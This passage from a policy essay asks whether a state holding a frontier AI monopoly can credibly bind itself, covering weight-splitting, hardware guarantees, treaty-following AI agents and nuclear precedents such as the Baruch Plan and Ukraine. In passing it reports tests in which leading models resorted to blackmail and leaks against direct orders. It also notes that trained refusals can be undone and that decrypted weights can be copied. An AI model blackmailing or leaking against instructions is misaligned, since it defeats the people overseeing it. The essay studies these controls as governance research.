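A joint body's promise is harder to make credible in other ways. An escrow agent is normally a third party with nothing to gain from the dispute, but in a joint body the countries guarding the devices would share the gains from a betrayal. The Netherlands might shut down its data centre to save itself, but it is less clear that it would do so to save Brazil. National laws, such as rules on covert action, would bind only the country that passed them. A nuclear-armed adversary can also threaten a preventive war if it finds the promise unconvincing, whereas an ordinary member can only threaten to stay out, which it can no longer do once it has joined.

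### Chips as a deposit

In an escrow, an independent party holds assets for two sides that do not trust each other. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies and agencies would keep using the chips remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host government could seize or destroy the chips.

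Chips suit this purpose better than money because the custodian never has to give them back. If it had to return money on a fixed date, an aggressive holder would wait for that date. The custodian could instead return the deposit some years after the holder reached a certain level of AI. That would give other states time to negotiate a new order or, unless a charter banned outside development, to develop their own AI.

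The deposit also has to stay large enough despite the power-shift problem. Patell and Guest propose increasing it as the holder's economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But it is hard to believe that a government on the verge of world domination would hold back to avoid losing artefacts.

A cheating holder would try to take the chips back by force. The custodian can destroy them as soon as it detects an attack on anyone, so the holder would have to strike the victim and the custodian at the same time. That makes the attack harder, but the custodian would have to recognise it quickly and then destroy machines that its own economy might by then depend on.

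Forethought's proposal to disperse the data centres applies the same principle to the project's everyday work, much as a 1946 proposal would have spread atomic plants among several countries. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States. If the other eight founders divided that half equally, each would have 6.25 percent of the total. An American government that seized the data centres on its own soil would then have eight times as much computing power as any other founder. The eight could match it only by pooling their machines, and they would also need working copies of the models and people who could run them.

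The founders' kill switches should stop the seized half from running. But an ordinary switch relies on a signal, which the host can block by cutting the line. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a mechanism in which each chip stops when its operating licence expires unless it receives a new one, signed with a secret key. Cutting the line would then shut the chips down once their licences expired. To keep them running, the host's engineers would have to tamper with the hardware, which takes longer but may be possible for a government with unlimited access to the building.

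### Dividing control of the weights

The members could also prevent anyone from running the model alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and describes several techniques. One splits every parameter into shares, which the parties use to calculate together without any of them seeing the whole. Another runs the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

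A simpler method gives each party a different piece of the model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this protects the owners. The experiments gave a would-be thief the complete training data or simulator but only some of the trained parameters, then measured how much more training it took to restore the model's performance on a standard set of images, Atari games and a three-dimensional game environment. The game-playing systems were harder to restore than the image models, and the difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how many parameters it contained. The paper concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. However, these models were tiny by today's standards, and a holder that had seized half of the world's frontier computing power would be unusually well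 placed to retrain the missing part.

Most proposals therefore combine encryption with a voting rule. For example, seven members might each hold one share of the key to the encrypted weights, and any five shares would unlock them.

| Size of coalition | Number of possible coalitions | Can it unlock the weights? | Can it prevent the others from unlocking them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 members | 28 | No | No |
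| 3 or 4 members | 70 | No | Yes |
| 5, 6 or 7 members | 29 | Yes | Yes |

If *k* of *n* members must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block, which here is three. A member that the others want to attack will refuse its own share, so it needs two of the other six to refuse as well. An outsider needs three of the seven to refuse. If the leading state has four partners that always vote with it, the lock protects neither the other two members nor any outsider.

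A leading state without enough partners might try to steal the shares. It holds one share and needs four of the other six. If it had a 30 percent chance of stealing each share, and the thefts were independent, it would succeed about 7 percent of the time. At 70 percent per share, it would succeed about 74 percent of the time. Dividing the key therefore helps a great deal against a mediocre thief but very little against an excellent one. The thefts would not be independent if all members stored their shares in the same type of device, because a single flaw might expose every share.

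But the leading state may not have to steal any keys. The key shares protect an encrypted file, and ordinary computers must decrypt the weights before they can run the model. Suppose five members approve a harmless medical project at a data centre in the leading state. The decrypted weights are then in the memory of machines that this state can reach. If it copies them, it no longer needs the other members' consent, and they cannot recall the copy. Secure enclaves could keep the weights hidden during use, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a model.

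The leading state could defeat the scheme by seizing the site, even if the weights stayed encrypted. It would have the chips, perhaps the training data, and many of the engineers who built the model, so it could train a replacement without asking for anyone's share of the key. Encryption would then have delayed it by some months, which would help the other members only if they had a hedge to use in that time.

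Dispersing the data centres across more countries makes a seizure by one member less decisive, but it also makes the weights harder to protect, because each additional site is another place from which a spy could steal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights at a few physical sites and warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

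### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie's larger proposal is to attach a small "guarantee processor" to every powerful AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could let a chip's owner prove claims about the chip's work without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

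In the basic design, every member of a group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so nobody can keep using an old set. A majority can extend the existing rules, so that no single government can extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign.

Members would have to trust whoever made the processor. To reduce this reliance, two rival blocs could each build one and connect them so that the chip locks if their outputs differ. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, this raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. They also suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, this test would catch at least one 63 percent of the time. The chance would be about 10 percent with 100 altered devices and 0.1 percent with one. The test is therefore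 a reasonable defence against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but a poor one against the theft of a finished model.

The worst failure would be for one member to discover a flaw that freed its own chips and then block any change to the rules, leaving every other member bound. Aarne and Petrie admit that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. They expect agreements based only on inspection to be more stable in most cases, because a state that catches another cheating can immediately abandon its own restrictions.

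Their calculation assumes two rivals of similar strength. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each side and victory in an AI race be worth *U*. A side that cheats first wins with probability *w*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Cheating is worth

*U*(1 − *d*)*w*

With *U* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.75, both sides keep the agreement if *d* is at least about 11 percent. Under a monopoly, nobody else is ready to race, so *w* is close to 1 and *d* must be at least about 33 percent. But the actual *d* would probably be lower than it is between two rivals, since a cheater without competitors has less reason to hurry. Chips that might hold two rivals to an agreement would therefore restrain a monopolist less.

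There is also disagreement about what the chips should guarantee. Aarne and Petrie distinguish *balance-of-power guarantees*, which prevent one state from getting too far ahead, from *sovereignty guarantees*, which let a state get ahead if it promises not to threaten others. Leading states would much prefer to give sovereignty guarantees because they could keep their lead. A weaker state has reason to ask for more while it still has some leverage. It can name today's dangerous technologies, such as missile defence, but by the time somebody invents one it didn't foresee, it may be too far behind to renegotiate. Forethought's promise not to violate the sovereignty of outsiders in good standing is a sovereignty guarantee, the kind leading states prefer.

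### AI that obeys a treaty

Developers could try to restrict the AI's conduct instead of the chips. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that follow their government's orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent would use some computing time to work out whether its plan was legal.

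Maas and Olasunkanmi's strongest reason for using treaty-following AI agents is that such agents would restore some of the resistance lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials. People in these jobs sometimes refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, and they may fear foreign sanctions or a trial under the next government. An AI "henchman" loyal only to its government has none of these restraints. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. They also think treaty-following agents could make a promise to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable.

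The agent itself refuses, so outside governments do not have to trigger this device, but they also cannot make the agent refuse. A cheating holder could run a second agent that was not trained to follow the treaty. It could also divide an attack into tasks that look innocent, or falsely tell the agent that an attack came from a foreign power station. Finally, it could retrain the agent. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo many kinds of trained refusal. Divided control of the weights would make retraining harder, so treaty-following AI depends on the lock described above.

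Even an honest holder could not be sure of the agent's judgment. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal relies on a model with probabilistic outputs, so the same clause might lead to different decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that attackers could hijack AI agents, and that in tests leading models resorted to blackmail and leaks even when directly ordered not to. They present the idea as promising only if researchers and governments can solve the remaining technical, legal and political problems.

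An agent that reliably followed the treaty would be most useful if the holder tried to reinterpret the charter. The agent could follow an independent tribunal's reading of disputed clauses instead of the holder's, if the members had appointed such a tribunal. But if the holder's own lawyers interpreted those clauses, the agent would carry out whatever they approved.

### Weapons that only defend

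Patell and Guest revive the idea of an "active shield", which Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon with a built-in constraint that limits or prevents its use for attack. It might fire only after detecting an enemy's aggression, or a missile might disable itself on entering a certain country's airspace. The electronic locks that some states put on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. They prevent unauthorised use by a rogue officer, but they don't stop the government that owns the codes from using the weapons.

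Other states would need to know that the constraint was real and that nobody could remove it. Aarne and Petrie, who consider similar limits for drones, ask what would stop the owner from swapping the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war began. Shields would also have to make up most of the holder's arsenal, since a thousand defensive drones would not reassure other states if the holder also had ten thousand normal ones.

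A weapon that unlocks only after an attack must be able to recognise one. The holder could stage an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would have a reason to argue for a test of aggression that it secretly knew how to fool. A limit on where a weapon works is easier to agree on and check, because the weapon only has to detect its location. But it would not stop the holder from attacking through computer networks, and it might stop a country from using its own missiles when it needed to strike an invader's bases.

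### Penalties that trigger themselves

An automatic penalty locks or destroys some of the attacker's key assets when a first strike is detected. A simple example from Patell and Guest is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. It has an advantage over escrow because no government has to find the courage to press it. Patell and Guest see a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

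A cheating holder would try to blind the sensors or keep its attack below the threshold. An enemy might try to make it look as if the holder had struck first, so that the holder lost its data centres just before a real war. The heavier the penalty, the more certain the holder would want to be that nobody could fake the signal. The members could include a way to cancel a mistaken penalty, but a holder powerful enough to attack might also be powerful enough to force the cancellation. They could limit the damage of a false alarm by locking the assets for a month instead of destroying them, but a holder might accept losing them for a month if it expected to gain domination.

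### Looking for secret projects

All of these devices apply to systems that the members know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two main tasks: checking that declared computing follows the rules, and making sure nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

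One proposal has six layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that record either the data passing between chips or measurements such as the chips' power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower protections, staff interviews and espionage. Each layer, if complete, should be able to detect a violation on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

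The layers based on people could begin soon, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

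States can also monitor one another without permission. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), they can detect large data centres and unusual patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments. These methods are weak against determined concealment, and they reveal little about what the software in a known data centre is doing. On-site inspectors can find out more if the host lets them in.

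A monopoly makes inspection easier outside the project, where any frontier training run is a violation, whatever its purpose. Inside the project, large-scale training is legal, so inspectors must establish what it is for. That is hard because a weapons programme could use the same chips and many of the same engineers as a medical one.

Inspection could also strengthen the holder. To enforce its monopoly, the holder would search every other country for secret laboratories, and in doing so learn a great deal about their industry and defences. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Inspection would also protect the weaker states only if their inspectors had equal access to the holder's buildings and the authority to keep searching after finding something that embarrassed the holder.

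### One failure can defeat several devices

A secret AI project in the leading state would make most of the devices irrelevant. The chips abroad, the divided keys and the treaty-following agents might all work perfectly while an unrestricted system at a secret site did the harm. Adding more devices to the known systems would not help, so the other devices aren't worth much unless inspection can find secret projects.

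**Successor systems** create a similar gap even if nobody builds anything in secret. AI already helps to develop the next generation of AI, and a model that respects the charter might help to build one that does not. Patell and Guest consider training each system to assist only with successors that carry the same guarantee. This would have to work for every generation, although developers cannot yet make even one system behave reliably. It would also make mistakes hard to correct, because a system that stops a dishonest holder from changing its rules would also stop an honest engineer from correcting them. Anyone who could make an AI's behaviour permanent could also do so with the wrong behaviour.

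**Dual-use inventions** can be used without the AI that produced them. Suppose the project develops a cheap sensor for studying ocean currents, and it turns out to detect submarines too. Even if the members locked every model the next day, the holder would still have the design. To prevent this, the members would have to restrict what AI may discover as well as what it may do, and they would probably lose useful research along with the dangerous kind. They could instead give every member the design, which would keep members from falling behind but do little to protect submarines.

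**A veto also makes defence harder.** In the seven-member example, an enemy that bribed or threatened three members could keep the weights locked while it attacked the other four. Cutting three members' communications might be enough. If each member had a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, at least three would be unreachable 2.6 percent of the time. If a cyberattack raised each member's chance to 30 percent, that would rise to 35 percent. Members might also use their vetoes too freely in peacetime. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a jointly controlled system is not worth sharing if the parties keep shutting down their portions of it.

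Aarne and Petrie suggest softening the veto by requiring the members' joint consent for research on new systems, while irrevocably permitting certain uses they had already approved. A hospital or an air-defence network would then keep running during a dispute. Defensive cyber tools are the difficult case, because a system that finds flaws in the members' own networks for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in Brazil's, and the holder could use what it had learned without another vote.

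### How much credibility is enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it against them. It might still be feasible, but only with major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. If adversaries doubt both points, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic, a combination of imperfect devices could be enough to prevent a war. For example, an active shield that offered no full guarantee would still be useful if it made a first strike likely to fail.

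Whether a set of devices reassures a government enough depends heavily on how likely it thought betrayal was to begin with. Suppose the devices have an even chance of stopping a betrayal. A government that puts the risk of betrayal at 12 percent can lower its estimate to 6 percent, which may be less than the danger of an uncontrolled race. A government that is certain of betrayal can lower its estimate only to 50 percent, and no sensible leader would stake a country's survival on that. The strict form of premise 4 would require both governments to refuse, but under the weak version of the conclusion, the first could join if it could operate one of the devices itself, such as a data centre on its own territory or, together with reliable partners, enough key shares to block.

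## What did states do when asked to give up their own nuclear weapons?

Premise 4 of the self-help argument is that a state must not stake its survival on a promise it cannot enforce. Since 1945, governments have made different choices about whether to follow that rule with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and Britain built their own bombs, Ukraine gave up the weapons on its soil, and most other countries promised never to acquire any.

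### An atomic monopoly under the United Nations

The closest precedent for a frontier AI monopoly is an American plan from March 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), for a committee that Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired with David Lilienthal. They thought relying on a simple ban was unrealistic, and they did not believe that adding inspectors would make a ban safe.

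The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other nuclear research and run safer reactors under licence.

In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). He wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since that lead would give it power beyond its legal rights. He also expected the Authority's legal monopoly on running dangerous plants to make inspection easier, because any such plant run by someone else would be a clear danger signal, whatever its stated purpose.

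*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that as long as all the plants were in the United States, other nations had no security except America's peaceful intentions or their own secret atomic projects. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries to create a "strategic balance", so that countries would not have to simply trust it. It could not defend a plant against the host country's army, and any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

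The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. Baruch was less confident, and thought it might produce its first bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. To lengthen the warning, the consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stocks small and, where possible, to "denature" them, or make them useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

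The plan fits the weak version of the self-help conclusion because it gave some states a plant that they could take over if the Authority failed. A country without a plant would have had no such hedge.

### Who would disarm first?

The balance would have existed only after a transition lasting years. Until then, the American plants would stay where they were. The consultants could therefore assure Americans that their country would be in a "favorable position" if the effort collapsed. They left the timing of most steps to negotiation, but said that the Authority had to get control of raw materials first.

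Under the conditions Baruch added, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the punishments for violators were settled. The strongest country in the world was using the self-help argument to explain why it could not disarm first. Baruch said that before a country gives up "winning weapons", it "must have more than words to reassure it".

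Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order.

| Proposal | What happens first | What happens later | If the process stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium resources | The United States gives up its bombs | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about the Soviet programme |
| Soviet | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | States work out a full system of control | The United States has no bombs and cannot be sure that nobody is secretly making them |

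Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the order of the stages in Baruch's plan was unfair. He said the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with: how far its scientists had got, and how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process after the early stages having given up very little.

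Two equally armed rivals can reduce their weapons in matching steps, so that neither falls far behind. That was impossible in 1946 because only one side had nuclear weapons. Whichever side acted first would have had to rely on the other to follow, which is the commitment problem.

### The dispute over the veto

Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto punishment by the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove that right for atomic violations. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances", according to Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), he argued that removing the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great powers themselves might be the violators. He also said that the American proposals were designed to secure a monopoly for one country,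 and that the Americans were using their continuing production of bombs to put political pressure on others.

A realist would find Gromyko's first objection odd, since great powers are the violators that matter most. But the veto was probably worth little to either side because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Without the veto, a majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but some state would still have had to fight it to enforce the decision.

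At the end of December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands all voted in favour, and none of them was close to having a bomb. For such countries, an international monopoly was an improvement on an American one. Their votes are only weak evidence against the prediction that no state will entrust its security to a monopoly holder, because voting for the report committed nobody to anything. Britain also voted for the report, and less than two weeks later it secretly decided to build its own bomb.

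### Could any version have succeeded?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson's proposal had succeeded. Chace attributes its failure to the growing hostility between the superpowers. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

One cause was Stalin, who had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their work. Newly released Soviet cables, examined by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely and in November 1946 approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Holloway warns that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since he also wanted to deny the United States any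 political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his.

American support was weak too. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the United States saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while its own army was rapidly shrinking, so it would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. Many officials also expected the country to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to fear an arms race. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

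Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have led to an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two superpowers of equal strength. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, their view is more convincing than Chace's, because Acheson's version would also have left the United States with the bomb throughout the transition. Its wording on the veto would have been more tactful, but Stalin would still have had to open his country to inspectors while only his rival had nuclear weapons.

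The episode is good evidence that a great power will refuse to depend on its main rival. But self-help may not have been the only reason for the refusal, because the two governments were also in conflict over Poland, Germany and Iran.

### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain had much better reasons to trust the United States. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, but during the war it moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner and received promises in return. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada initialled a memorandum on "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

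Within months, the three governments were arguing about what those words meant. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reports that, according to Canadian diplomats, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was urging Canada to take a strong position on the wording.

Congress ended the argument that August with the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share information about making atomic weapons with any foreign country, including wartime partners. Congress had not made the promise to Britain, and most members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, so the promise failed without anyone plotting against Britain. A frontier AI charter that depended on one government's word could fail in the same way if that country's legislature did not feel bound by it.

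In January 1947, Attlee and a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested its first device in October 1952.

Two facts make this a less clear case of self-help between friends than it looks. NATO did not exist until 1949, so Britain had no American promise to defend it when it made the decision. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, also found that ministers acted on an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon, rather than in response to an immediate military threat. The records do not make it easy to tell how much Britain wanted the bomb for survival and how much for status.

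Canada had also taken part in the wartime project, and the McMahon Act shut it out too. It had uranium and skilled nuclear scientists, yet it never built a bomb. It may have been less worried because the United States could hardly defend itself without defending Canada. If so, the loss of the promise mattered less than whether the stronger country would have reason to help without one.

Britain also regained American cooperation by building the bomb. In 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs, Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons themselves. Britain's programme was both a hedge and a bargaining asset, since the Americans were more willing to share with a country that could manage without them.

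### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Defenders of premise 4 mention Ukraine most often. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukrainian forces guarded them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine's engineers had built many of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles and might eventually have replaced the Russian controls. But the country had no industry for making or maintaining warheads, and its economy was collapsing. So Ukraine was giving up a possible future deterrent more than a working one.

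In 1993, Mearsheimer argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons on its territory. He thought its conventional forces could not hold off Russia and no Western country would seriously guarantee its defense, so only a nuclear deterrent could reliably keep the peace. In the same issue, Steven Miller, another specialist in international security, argued against keeping them. He thought Ukraine would have to build a safe and survivable force while Russia watched, and might provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. It would also risk losing Western support.

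Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain in December 1994. The three powers promised:

- to respect Ukraine's independence and its existing borders;
- not to use or threaten force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows;
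- not to coerce it economically;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies;
- to seek immediate action by the Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons;
- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment. Even the promise to go to the Security Council covered only aggression with nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto whatever the Council proposed. Baruch had argued in 1946 that a veto must not protect those who break their agreements.

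The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In 2014, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. His foreign minister later claimed that the memorandum had only obliged Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Both men reinterpreted the promise instead of openly rejecting it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It vetoed Security Council resolutions in both 2014 and 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and supplied weapons, but did not send troops to fight.

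Mearsheimer's warning about the guarantee was correct, but it is harder to say whether his advice was, because nobody knows whether Ukraine could have built a usable deterrent or whether Russia would have attacked in the 1990s to stop it. The bargain also helped Ukraine become a recognised state with Western partners, who armed it when Russia invaded. The memorandum is a poor test of strong charters because it contained none of the provisions that might make one credible. Ukraine had no deposit to seize and no way to recover the weapons, and the most important promise came from Russia, the country it feared.

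Mearsheimer also predicted that Ukraine was unlikely to hand its weapons to Russia, the state it feared most, but Ukraine did so within three years. This undermines the claim that governments will always follow the rule in premise 4, even though what later happened to Ukraine is the best-known reason to think they should.

### Why did most states renounce the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is evidence against the prediction on a much larger scale. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. More than 180 other countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspection. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith about disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal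 in 2003.

Most governments have thus accepted a permanent military disadvantage by treaty. Whether this refutes the self-help argument depends on why they did so.

Security guarantees explain why some of the states most capable of building nuclear weapons went without them. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection. They exchanged one form of dependence for another, so they count against premise 4.

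American pressure was important when a country under US protection tried to get a bomb anyway. In the 1970s, the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on it to stop their weapons programmes. A realist can easily accept these cases, because the weaker states yielded to power rather than coming to trust a promise. The cases also suggest how the holder of an AI monopoly might get reluctant states to sign its charter.

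Most of the treaty's members probably joined because they could not have afforded a bomb or had no enemy that would have justified one. They gave up little by signing, and were assured that their neighbours would not build bombs either. Brazil and Argentina, which had competing nuclear programmes, began inspecting each other's facilities in the early 1990s and later joined the treaty. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, but it dismantled them before joining in 1991, even though no great power had promised to defend it. Its government no longer felt threatened once the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola.

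**Norms** may also have made a difference. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what it meant to have the bomb. Testing one had brought France prestige in the 1960s, but by the 1990s keeping its weapons would have grouped Ukraine with countries such as North Korea. The effect of norms is hard to separate from that of pressure, though, because a government that breaks a norm usually expects punishment as well as disapproval.

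The treaty also requires less than the complete trust that premise 4 forbids. A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it may keep reactors, scientists and factories while it belongs. Japan, for example, could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. An industrial country that joins therefore promises not to build a bomb but keeps much of the ability to build one. Poorer members have no such fallback, but most of them could not have built a bomb whether they signed or not.

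### Prediction and advice

Premise 4 is false as a prediction about all states, since Ukraine and South Africa gave up weapons and most countries have promised not to seek them. The record fits much better with a narrower prediction that a state will refuse if it has a dangerous rival, the means to build its own weapons, and no protector it trusts. The Soviet Union met all three conditions. Britain probably did too, if its ministers doubted American help. Even this version has exceptions. Ukraine gave up its weapons despite having a dangerous neighbour and no protector, though it was under heavy pressure and it was doubtful whether it had the means to build its own.

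This pattern resembles the result of the bargaining model described earlier, in which strong outsiders resist and weak ones sign. If the same happened with AI, Brazil might sign a charter that China rejected, leaving the monopoly without the state whose membership mattered most.

Testing the advice would instead require knowing whether the states that gave up nuclear weapons were safer than they would have been with them, which we cannot observe. Most members of the treaty have never been invaded by a nuclear power, but many of them would have been safe anyway. Libya ended its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government. The cases of Libya and Ukraine give a state with serious enemies a reason to keep a hedge, but they do not justify every state building a bomb, since building one can also provoke a war.

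### Where the comparison with AI fails

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty live in a world with several nuclear powers that check one another. A country that Washington threatened during the Cold War could turn to Moscow, and neither superpower could attack the other's friends without risking a nuclear war. Under a frontier AI monopoly, a threatened country would have no second holder to turn to. The fact that so many states accepted living without nuclear weapons may therefore be weak evidence about whether they would accept a monopoly on AI.

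The American atomic monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949, is a closer match. The United States did not use it to conquer anyone, but it also lacked a decisive strategic advantage. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union also had a large army in Europe. Other states could still hurt the United States, so American restraint is the kind of record that Patell and Guest consider a poor guide.

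Nuclear weapons are also easier to define and count than AI capability. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can track mines, plants and stockpiles. The consultants in 1946 admitted, though, that the line between dangerous and safe activities was not sharp and might move. That line is much harder to draw for AI, because the same chips and models can serve a hospital or a cyberattack, and private companies already sell AI around the world. A state that gave up frontier AI would lose its civilian uses as well as a weapon, and would find it harder to check that the holder was keeping its commitments.

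Joining an AI charter may also be harder to reverse than joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A country that left the treaty after 30 years could still deter an attacker with a fairly simple bomb, even if the nuclear powers had improved theirs in the meantime. After 30 years under an AI charter, a country that left might be unable to build systems good enough to protect it.

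## Do allies already entrust their survival to the United States?

For about seventy years, Germany, Japan and South Korea have relied on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This kind of promise from a stronger state to an ally is called extended deterrence. None of the three has its own nuclear weapons, though each has faced a nuclear-armed neighbour or rival, and none could force the United States to keep its promise.

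The four premises of the self-help argument describe these countries fairly well if we replace "frontier AI" with "nuclear weapons". No authority can compel the United States to defend them, they could not hold out for long alone against a nuclear superpower, and American presidents and their intentions change. If a state must never stake its survival on such a promise, no state can accept another's nuclear protection, yet some of the richest and most capable states have done so. The stakes were high, since the Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Germany.

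A critic of the self-help argument can add that the promise these allies trust is harder to keep than an AI charter would be. To defend Seoul, an American president might have to risk losing Los Angeles. The holder of a frontier AI monopoly could keep much of its charter by leaving other countries alone. If governments can rely on the American promise, it seems odd to say that they cannot rely on the charter.

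### Why would anyone believe it?

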